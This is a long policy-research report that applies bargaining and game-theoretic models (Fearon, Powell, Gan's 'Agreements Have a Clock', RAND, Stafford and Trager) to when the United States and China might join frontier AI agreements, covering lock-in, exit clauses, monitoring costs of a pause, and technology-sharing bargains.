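If China is catching up, the United States is the declining side, even though it is ahead. Washington has to assume that once China has equal capabilities, it will ask for more than it accepted when it was behind, and that nobody will be able to refuse. This makes an early Chinese signature worth less to Washington, which will either offer less for it or insist on rules that keep China from catching up. Friedman's warning about containment applies to such rules.

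A rising state can make itself more believable by transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that it may gain from doing so, because this removes the rival's reason to attack. European powers once did something similar, called "compensation", when a state that had gained territory let the others make matching gains. China could likewise accept an inspected ceiling on training runs to avoid tighter chip controls or sabotage. It might do so early, despite disliking the terms, if the alternative was a rival determined to stop its rise.

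If the leader is pulling away, the roles reverse. The follower has more leverage now than it will have later, and the leader's promises will become harder to enforce. Institutions that restrain the leader are one answer, though they have the weaknesses that Patell and Guest found. Bargaining theory suggests another, which is to take the benefits early. The follower should prefer chips delivered now, or joint control over hardware, to a share of profits in ten years. This does not always solve the problem, because in Fearon's model the declining state may fight even when it gets everything in the first period.

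The theory assumes that both governments know whose relative power is growing. In practice they may disagree, and their beliefs will affect their decisions more than the true trend does. If Washington fears that its lead will vanish while Beijing fears that American systems will soon improve themselves to a point where China can't catch up, both will want to settle terms quickly. If each expects its position to improve, both will want to wait, which makes an early agreement less likely.

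### Acting by force before the shift

The more destructive an action would be, the less tempting it is to take it before a shift in power. In Powell's treatment of preventive war, patient states fight if D(1 − d) > d, where D is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to lead to war, but no shift is large enough if it destroys half or more.

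A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half, so on these assumptions neither would start one just to stop the other from winning an AI race. Fearon also argues, in a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most tasks, is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep systems off networks or move its weapons around.

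Limited attacks destroy so little that a cyberattack on a data centre or the sabotage of a chip plant might look worthwhile even for a fairly modest delay, provided it did not escalate. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that such attacks might stay covert, and it is hard to deter an attacker whom nobody can identify. He also thinks beliefs matter more than technical facts. A government might act because it feared a disarming strike that was actually impossible, and Miles Brundage warns in the same collection of a perceived "imperative to strike first".

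The contributors disagree about whether a fast race makes this worse. Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other has is more dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Powell's condition partly supports Brundage, because a rapid shift in power is harder to bargain over. Fearon's point about private information supports Kreps.

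*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. This kind of reasoning can't support a much more precise estimate than "significant". *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

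The possibility of force still affects the decision to join, because it worsens the outside option. A follower that refuses an agreement and keeps racing risks sabotage, and so does a leader whose rival sees no other way to slow it down. The ways to avert an attack that Mueller lists include better defences, the threat of retaliation, reassurance and reward, and a regime that shared technology would be one such reward. A follower whose main leverage is the ability to disrupt the leader's programme should negotiate before the programme becomes too well protected.

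### Why durable agreements take longer to reach

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) addresses a problem with agreements that both sides expect to last. It combines the choice among several acceptable deals, which Krasner had stressed, with the problem of cheating afterwards.

Fearon's model has two stages. In the first, two states can adopt either of two deals. Each prefers a different one, and both hold out until one gives in. In the second, they carry out the deal they chose, and each can gain briefly by cheating until the other notices and retaliates. They are more likely to keep an agreement if they care a lot about the future, detect violations quickly, gain little from cheating and would suffer badly without a deal.

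But a state that cares about the future also has more reason to hold out. It would live with the better deal for a long time, and another year of delay seems a small price. Let x and y be the value to one state of its better and worse deal, r the rate at which both states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ their yearly costs of having no agreement. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

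(x − y) / r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)].

In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 per cent. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same formula gives an expected delay of two years, and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to about 39 per cent. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side is likely to concede immediately.

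States agree more quickly when an agreement will matter only for a short time, because months of arguing would use up much of the benefit. A frontier AI regime would matter for a very long time. Scher and colleagues think their halt might last for decades, so even slightly better terms would be worth a long delay.

The state that suffers less without an agreement can hold out longer and tends to get its preferred deal. When neither side knows how much the other is suffering, each can also learn this by holding out. If China turned down the first serious American offer, the United States might not be able to tell whether China was bluffing, could tolerate waiting, or would never join.

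A state that is ahead may also hold out for better terms. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage for little in return. He supported a proposal for mutual aerial inspection that year mainly to relieve public pressure for arms control. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon thinks they did want to end the race, but on terms they expected the Soviets to accept later. An American administration that believed chip controls were slowly exhausting China could reason as Dulles did and never make the offer to join that this report assumes.

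Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, which limits how far it applies, because real negotiators can often split the difference. If they can do so and also know each other's position, standard models predict that they will agree at once. If they don't know each other's position, some models predict quick agreement and others long delay. The parties can easily compromise on a training threshold by choosing a number of operations between their two proposals. Council seats and veto rights are harder to divide, so they are more likely to cause a long standoff.

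The other limit is enforcement. States have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to fail, so when they think monitoring is impossible, they sign vague declarations or do not negotiate at all. The quality of monitoring, covered in detail with the next group of models, therefore affects whether any state is really holding out for better terms. As inspection improves, governments may argue harder over terms because they expect them to be enforced.

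### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A state can join a regime now or wait and decide later. If it joins, it gets *a* today. Today's terms still apply later with probability *k*, which measures lock-in. Otherwise the state renegotiates as a member and can expect terms worth *E_in*. If it waits, it gets *n* today and can expect terms worth *E_out* later. *W* is the weight of the whole future relative to today. The state does better by joining now if

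a − n ≥ W[k(E_out − a) + (1 − k)(E_out − E_in)].

The left side is what the state gains immediately, and the right side is what it gives up later, either because old terms still bind it or because membership has weakened its bargaining position.

Let a = 0.30, n = 0.20 and W = 3, so the immediate gain is 0.10. Later terms are worth 0.45 to the state if it catches up, which happens with probability *q*, and 0.10 if it does not. At first, assume that membership has no effect on catching up, so *E_in* equals *E_out*.

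| Chance of catching up (q) | Chance that terms persist (k) | E_out | E_in | Later cost of joining (right side) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.027 | Join |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.216 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.072 | Join |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.177 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.351 | Join |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.117 | Join |

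With strong lock-in, the better choice switches from joining to waiting at a *q* of about 0.68. A state that is fairly hopeful of catching up should still join, because the immediate gain outweighs the small future loss. A state that is very confident should wait, unless lock-in is weak, so that the terms are likely to change, and membership does not slow its progress. In the fourth row, membership does slow its progress, which lowers its expected later terms from 0.38 to 0.33 and makes waiting better.

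Lock-in therefore makes joining less attractive to a rising state and more attractive to a falling one. A state with a 20 per cent chance of catching up gains from joining in both of the last two rows, and gains roughly twice as much when the terms are durable. It would accept being somewhat worse off today to keep terms it could not get later. The dividing line is at a *q* of about 0.57, where the terms a state can expect later are worth the same as those it could have now.

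The other parameters can matter as much as the follower's prospects. If *W* is 10 instead of 3, a strongly locked-in deal stops being attractive at a *q* of about 0.60, which illustrates Fearon's hold-out effect. If chip controls cut the outside payoff *n* from 0.20 to 0.05, the confident state in the second row joins after all. This is an example of Gruber's go-it-alone power, and the state may well resent it. Raising *a* from 0.30 to 0.34 has the same effect without a threat, so a leader that wants a rising state to sign early may need to improve its offer only slightly.

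The example's worst simplification is probably that it treats lock-in as independent of who wins. Suppose instead that the terms bind the state if it catches up, but that a dominant leader discards them if the state does not. With *q* at 0.6, membership is then worth 0.22 later, while waiting is worth 0.31. The later loss from joining rises from 0.027 to 0.27, so the state should wait. This is the commitment problem again, and before signing, a follower needs to ask whether the terms would survive if it failed to catch up, which is when it would need them most.

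The example also keeps *q* fixed when the state waits. That is reasonable for Brazil but doubtful for China, because the race that followed its refusal might reduce its chance of catching up. The example has only one later date, so the state cannot watch events and decide again each year, and nothing guarantees that a second offer will come. The payoffs also leave out the danger of an AI catastrophe, which is the main reason for proposing such a regime. If that danger is large and an agreement would reduce it, waiting is worse than calculated here.

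### Exit and revision clauses

A regime can appeal to a rising state by including clauses that make it easier to change the terms or leave. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied how treaties use such clauses, and Finke (2026) draws on her work in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* to ask how a limit on training compute should end.

Lennart Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that a few less capable states stay out, and that members comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the earlier arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mostly cover withdrawal by individual states. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars a state from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty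 implies it.

He recommends a fixed initial period, during which members could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use the period to work out when it would be safe to raise the limit. A follower would find this easier to accept than a permanent ceiling. But it would have to sign before it knew the conditions for raising the limit, so it would care a good deal about who ran the organisation.

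Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members need enough warning to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is twelve months, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so he recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010. Finke adds that this assumes construction does not get faster and members cannot reliably see an outsider's build-up coming.

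Four months may suit members worried about an outsider, but the scenario barely covers members' worries about each other. A rising member could give notice, leave and start a larger training run while its partners were still preparing. The exit clause makes the agreement safer for a state that expects to gain ground but less valuable to one that expects to fall behind. In the worked example, cutting *k* from 0.9 to 0.3 brings in the confident follower but roughly halves the pessimistic follower's gain from joining. An easy exit also weakens the followers' commitment, so the leader may offer less in return for it.

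A revision clause is also less useful to the follower if the regime slows its progress. With *q* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.3, the follower should join only if it expects later terms of about 0.37 or more as a member, compared with 0.38 outside. A promise to renegotiate in five years is worth little to a country that is banned in the meantime from the research it needs to catch up. Such a country would do better to bargain over what it may do during those years, such as matching a chipmaking process that its rival already has.

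If a limit has a fixed expiry date, Finke expects developers who think it will lapse to spend the final years preparing for a burst of activity, and interest groups to concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. States might also race to strengthen their position before the new talks. A limit that rises when members meet agreed safety conditions would be less prone to these problems. But safety is harder to verify than a date, and governments may not want a panel of experts to decide when they can resume building.

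### Insurance before anyone knows who will win

Two rivals can agree to share the outcome while neither knows who will win, instead of loosening the terms. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for such deals between the United States and China. Like fire insurance, these deals have to be made before the outcome is known.

Suppose two countries each control 10 units of resources now and have an even chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. Forethought assumes that each additional unit matters less to a country that already has many, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

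Whatever the odds, there is some split that both sides should prefer to gambling on winning. An equal split, however, appeals to both only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. The expected benefit of a deal shrinks over time because the parties learn who is ahead, so in theory both should prefer to agree early.

This kind of caution can reverse the answer in the worked example. With *q* at 0.8 and strong lock-in, the follower should wait if it cares only about its average outcome. If it values resources as Forethought assumes, it should join, because it gives much more weight to the 20 per cent chance of ending up with 0.10. Even a confident follower may therefore want to insure against being wrong.

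Even if both parties want insurance, they still have to agree on how to divide the gains. If the follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning in Forethought's example, the gamble is worth about 6 units to it and about 1,585 to the leader. Any deal that gives the follower between 6 and roughly 8,400 of the 10,000 units leaves both better off. Because that range is so wide and the agreement is meant to last indefinitely, Fearon's 1998 model implies that the parties would bargain hard. The uncertainty that made the deal possible might disappear while they negotiated.

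Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A fire insurer pays because a court can make it pay. Here the winner would have to hand over half the world's future resources when nobody could compel it to, which is an almost pure commitment problem. Forethought acknowledges this and considers several remedies. The two countries could grow in step, each able to punish small violations before they became decisive. They could also build AI systems that carried out the agreement even against their owners' wishes, or jointly create a force strong enough to police both of them. These systems do not exist yet, and a country might be able to develop a decisive technology in secret. Forethought is still more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but it gives little evidence beyond the arguments themselves.

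The winner would have to give up less under a smaller deal. Forethought suggests covering only the resources that the two countries could use in the next twenty years or so, with new talks towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. But if one country had pulled far ahead by the time of the new talks, the next agreement would reflect its power, and the first would have insured the weaker country only until then.

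## Formal models of AI agreements between a leader and a follower

An agreement protects the weaker country only while both sides keep to it. Either could secretly keep developing AI, and the other would need time to notice and respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University calculates how much time a country would have to do so during a pause like the one in Plan A. That time shrinks as the pause goes on, until the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections they need. Other researchers have modelled different bargains between a leader and a follower, and not all of them agree with Gan that a small gap between the two makes agreement harder.

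### Why a six-month lead can take a year to close

The lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level if both keep working. Catch-up time is the number it needs if the leader stops. Catch-up time can be much longer than the lead because of diffusion, which is the progress a follower makes from the leader's published, copied or leaked work. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it has to rely on its own research, which is slower.

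Suppose the follower's own research moves it forward at speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the follower is keeping pace with the leader, the lead is G/(a + δG) months. If the leader then stops, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a.

The ratio *u* is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the lead is six months and the follower takes twelve months to catch up, *u* is about 3.9, so about 80 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. The follower closes roughly 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

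Gan inferred the amount of diffusion rather than measuring it. The AI Futures Project proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve, and Gan calculated how much diffusion would make both true. A four-month lead would require diffusion to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead 58 per cent. In the main version of the model, where AI also speeds up AI research, a six-month lead implies 81 per cent. The follower's own research would then achieve no more than the leader could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. If China's laboratories make much more progress than that on their own, they would take well under a year to catch up with a leader that had halted.

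### What the follower's signature is worth

The leader could use some of this time without any agreement. In Gan's simulations, a race at full speed has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The simulated leader can pause alone for at most twelve months before the follower overtakes it. If it works on safety during that pause, the risk falls to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a joint pause of the same length.

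The follower's signature adds very little in the first year. It matters more later because a joint pause can continue, reducing the risk to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. A follower therefore has much more leverage over a leader that wants a long pause than over one that wants a short pause. These figures assume that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field then removes the danger from its rival's programme. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

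### Deterring a secret advance at an acceptable cost

Gan then gives each country a value for four possible outcomes.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In this model, each country values survival at 1 and control over the most advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each therefore receives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one secretly advances while the other stays paused, the country that cheats receives 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

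The leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then secretly decides whether to comply. If inspectors catch a country cheating within the response window, the other country restarts its programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. When the follower cheats, this window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart.

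Monitoring must make cheating unattractive. A country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 if inspectors catch it cheating, so it does better to comply once the chance of detection reaches about 32 per cent. With a twelve-month window, inspectors must be able to find a violation within 31 months on average. To meet the participation condition, monitoring must also reduce each country's payoff by less than 1.5, the difference between cooperating (2.5) and racing (1.0).

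At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86, more than half of what it gains from the agreement. A shorter window costs more because inspectors must find violations faster. At 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, the cost reaches 1.5 and cancels each country's gain.

An agreement can pass the deterrence test even though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a cheat would have about an even chance of success even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring from the first day. At these prices, the agreement would be far too expensive for a government that wanted to be nearly certain of catching its rival.

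### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. The new chips serve customers and safety research, but a government could secretly move them to capability research. The capability gap stays the same while the follower's ability to close it grows.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
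|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still renew the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time passes the critical window at month 18.9, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

In Powell's theory, the parties bargain over a shift in power that they foresee. Here, a government that judged the balance of power by comparing the two countries' best models would see no change, and would have to track its rival's chips to detect the shift.

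The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on that growth in compute. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If an agreement stopped the stock of chips from growing, the catch-up time would stop falling. Both Plan A and the MIRI draft would put chips under joint control. Gan also assumes that a cheating follower restarts its normal programme, whereas the AI Futures Project expects a hidden programme to have only 1.5 per cent of the chips. A regime that controlled hardware effectively might therefore last much longer than 18.9 months.

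### What moves the date

The table gives the last month in which both countries would still agree to continue, changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
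| The leader expects 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader expects 45 per cent of control in a race | 25.7 |
| The follower has equal compute but is still six months behind | Never possible |

The proposed pause in the example lasts 36 months. The model stops applying at 31.8, the figure in the second row, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

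A high inspection cost can prevent an agreement. Gan sets the cost at 27 units for each finding per month, and above about 47 the two countries would not agree even at the start. Joint safety research makes cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable, so both countries will pay more for monitoring.

A small change in who expects to win a race also has a large effect on how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control, the follower's gain from cooperating falls only from 1.50 to 1.44. But cooperation is worth less to the follower, while a successful breakout is still worth 3.2, so the extra reward for cheating rises from 0.70 to 0.88. The critical window lengthens to 8.94 months, and the agreement ends about eight months sooner. A leader that wants a long pause could reduce the follower's incentive to cheat by giving it a larger share of the agreement's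 benefits.

A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. It would catch up 4.4 months after the pause starts, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That much monitoring is too expensive at the normal price. At half the price, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and the leader and follower could at least begin an agreement.

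The leader could lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up by making its own work harder to copy. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months. In this model, such measures make cheating easier to deter, though Beijing would call them containment. A follower that accepted some of them could ask for something in return.

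### When a race would probably end in catastrophe

The risks assumed in the payoffs above are much lower than those in Gan's own simulations, which give a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With the simulated risks, the leader's threat to restart is not credible, because a leader that discovered cheating would do better to stay paused and let its rival win than to join a race that would probably destroy both. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating.

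Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader would again be willing to restart if it caught the follower. Monitoring then works until month 10.4, when it becomes too expensive, so agreement is possible only between those two dates. Gan does not explain how the countries would get through the first six months, when neither could deter the other. They might rely on trust, or the follower might not have a secret programme ready, but the game includes neither possibility.

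A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily help the countries cooperate. If development at full speed carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart would be believable from the first day, but the countries would gain much less from avoiding a race. They would cooperate for only about three days at the normal price of monitoring, and until month 5.3 at half that price. So governments that agree AI is dangerous may still disagree about whether a pause can work, because they differ on how dangerous it is.

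### Chosen payoffs and no second offer

Gan states that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring price is just as arbitrary. The 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that a pause gets harder to police as compute accumulates is more reliable, because it holds for a wide range of values.

Gan also assumes that a country wins as soon as it overtakes its paused rival, which may overstate the reward for cheating. In the calibrated example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it to disable its rival's programme.

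For a state deciding when to join, the model's most important omission is a second offer. Refusal leads straight to a race, so the model shows whether a follower would prefer a given agreement to racing at a given date, but not whether it should refuse and hold out for a better offer, as Fearon's states do. The "months" in the model also measure time during a pause that is already under way. A follower that waited a year before signing would have spent that year catching up, so the calculation would start from a smaller gap.

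Even when both tests are met, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China in a game where cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet both end up sabotaging each other. In that model, cumulative dangers such as misuse or misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation. If the real alternative to an agreement is sabotage rather than a race, a follower's outside option may be worse than Gan's 1.0.

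### Whether cheating would pay at all

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, work out when that assumption is right. Two identical countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that stays at normal speed while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

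(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by being the only one to accelerate. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4, and a cautious country's chance of being first falls from 50 to 30 per cent if its rival accelerates. The gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the harm from the extra danger is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the harm is 2, mutual restraint becomes stable, though each will still race if it expects the other to.

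The RAND model also has a version that repeats until somebody develops AGI. In this version, the threat of retaliation can hold an agreement together if AGI seems far away and both countries benefit more in the meantime from joint restraint than from racing. That is an argument for agreeing early, although governments whose companies profit from faster development may doubt that restraint benefits them more. Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, so the model does not cover how the size of a lead affects a follower.

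Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer joint restraint if it could trust the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, racing would also make war between great powers and loss of control over the AI more likely.

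Gan's payoffs give a lone breakout a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. That chance would only have to rise above 34 per cent, with everything else unchanged, for a successful breakout to be worth less than cooperation. Inspectors would then only have to reassure each side that the other also understood the danger, which is much easier. Whether Washington and Beijing need expensive monitoring may therefore depend on how risky each thinks a successful breakout would be.

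### Whether a likely winner would join

The leader might also refuse an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, ask whether a leader that expects to win would enter one. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a proposed security processor, built into an AI chip and protected against tampering. It would let the chip's owner prove what the chip had been doing, or block work that broke agreed rules.

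They set the value of cooperation at 1. Winning a race is worth *W*, and both losing it and suffering a catastrophe are worth nothing. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is a country's chance of winning if it does not, the country prefers the agreement when

W(1 − d)p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that *W* is no more than 1.5 and that *d*, the risk of catastrophe, is at least 0.1. At those limits, a country joins if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent. They also write that, given plausible values, joining may be worthwhile even for a side with an 80 per cent chance. With *W* at 1.5, that requires a risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent.

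They also suggest that a follower could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. At the limits just given, racing is worth 1.08 to a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning and 0.27 to the follower. If the follower transferred 0.09 of its share to the leader, both would prefer the agreement to racing. In this model, a weak follower has more to gain from signing than the leader does, so it should be willing to make concessions, whereas the debate over joining a US-led regime usually focuses on what Washington would have to offer.

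The model probably exaggerates the follower's weakness, because it assigns a value of zero to both losing the race and a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would likely prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead, racing would be worth about 0.49 to the follower and 1.13 to the leader. The follower would then have less reason to make concessions, and the leader would demand larger ones. The result also depends on how much the leader values winning. A leader that valued winning twice as much as cooperation and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent would refuse an agreement whenever its chance of winning was above 56 per cent.

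Hardware of this kind could lower the monitoring costs that limit Gan's pause. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that only verify what chips do from agreements in which the chips also enforce the rules. Verification alone exposes violations quickly, but it leaves every country with a large amount of unrestricted computing power that it could immediately use to race. Enforcement makes cheating harder, but a country that bypassed the restrictions would gain a larger advantage because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. A follower that doubted its ability to find such flaws, or suspected that the leader already knew of one, would have reason to prefer an agreement that only verifies.

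### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, studies a different bargain, in which the follower stops its own research on the most powerful systems and the leader shares some of its less advanced discoveries. The follower gets technology without paying to develop it, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both also face fewer accidents, because only one country is trying out new systems and the follower receives only what the leader has already tested.

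In the model, the leader and the follower each decide in every period whether to do research. A discovery may produce transformative AI, which ends the race, but research can also cause an accident that harms both countries. Under the agreement, the follower does no research, and the leader shares one older discovery with it for each new one the leader makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, the agreement ends permanently.

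Without a deal, a follower that is far enough behind stops its research if the benefits of ordinary AI are low. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the benefits are higher, the follower continues however far behind it is, and the leader has to decide whether stopping it is worth what the leader would have to give up. This can produce what they call the Goldilocks effect, where a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

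In one numerical example, both countries accept the deal when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader sees too little danger to share. The Goldilocks effect also requires high stakes. When the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in each period, the countries reach no deal at any gap, because the leader is no longer worried enough to share.

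Stafford and Trager find that offering the follower money sometimes fails where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays a lump sum, the follower can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the follower falls further behind while it does no research, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower anticipates this and refuses at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the follower remains able to resume the race.

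By this reasoning, Plan A's promise of AI access and shared wealth for other countries is weaker than it looks, because a country that only uses another's AI does not learn how to build its own. Technical knowledge would protect India or France better than a larger payment would if the leader later changed its mind.

The bargain also needs less inspection than Gan's pause. Stafford and Trager modeled one version in which the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research, and another in which the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered. Some agreements held in each case. A follower that cheats has to fund its own research and risks an accident that would reveal the cheating, when it already receives a steady supply of technology for free. Others failed, especially where the final breakthrough was likely to come soon enough to make secret research worthwhile.

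Joining this kind of regime is a large sacrifice for the follower, because the leader continues towards transformative AI and is certain to reach it first. The follower stays a fixed distance behind until then, and nothing in the model restrains the leader afterwards. A government that feared American domination would, by joining, give up its only way of preventing it. The historical case offered for the model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. But those states already knew what nuclear weapons could do, whereas a state asked to give up transformative AI would not know what it was leaving to others.

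### What a small gap does

| Model | What the countries agree to | Effect of a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Both pause and monitor each other | Usually harmful, because there is less time to respond to cheating |
| Aarne and Petrie | Both accept equal limits | Helpful, because the leader is less sure of winning |
| Stafford and Trager | The follower stops and the leader shares technology | Harmful if very small, because the follower would rather race |

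A follower very close behind the leader is hard to bring into an agreement in both Gan's model and Stafford and Trager's, but for different reasons. In Gan's model, the follower could overtake a paused leader before anyone reacted, while in Stafford and Trager's it thinks it can win and does not want to settle for second place. Spending money on inspection would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

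Aarne and Petrie reach the opposite conclusion because they focus on the leader. As the gap closes, the leader's chance of winning falls towards one half, and an equal agreement becomes more attractive to it. Stafford and Trager similarly find that a leader too far ahead won't share. Gan's model does not include this effect because the size of the lead and the expected division of control are separate assumptions. Gan acknowledges that a wider lead could give the leader more time to respond and also improve its chance of winning a race, and that these two effects would then work against each other.

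Together, the models give some support to the idea that agreement is easiest when the gap between leader and follower is moderate, but they don't establish how many months that is. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries, and Aarne and Petrie measure it in chances of winning. Gan measures it in months, but the figures depend on a guessed price for monitoring.

The disagreement matters for a follower that is catching up and holding out for better terms. Waiting may make the leader more willing to treat it as an equal, as the previous section's theory of bargaining suggests, but policing the deal may also come to cost more than the two countries would pay. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether inspection becomes cheaper in the meantime, so a follower that plans to wait has a good reason to help develop verification technology now.

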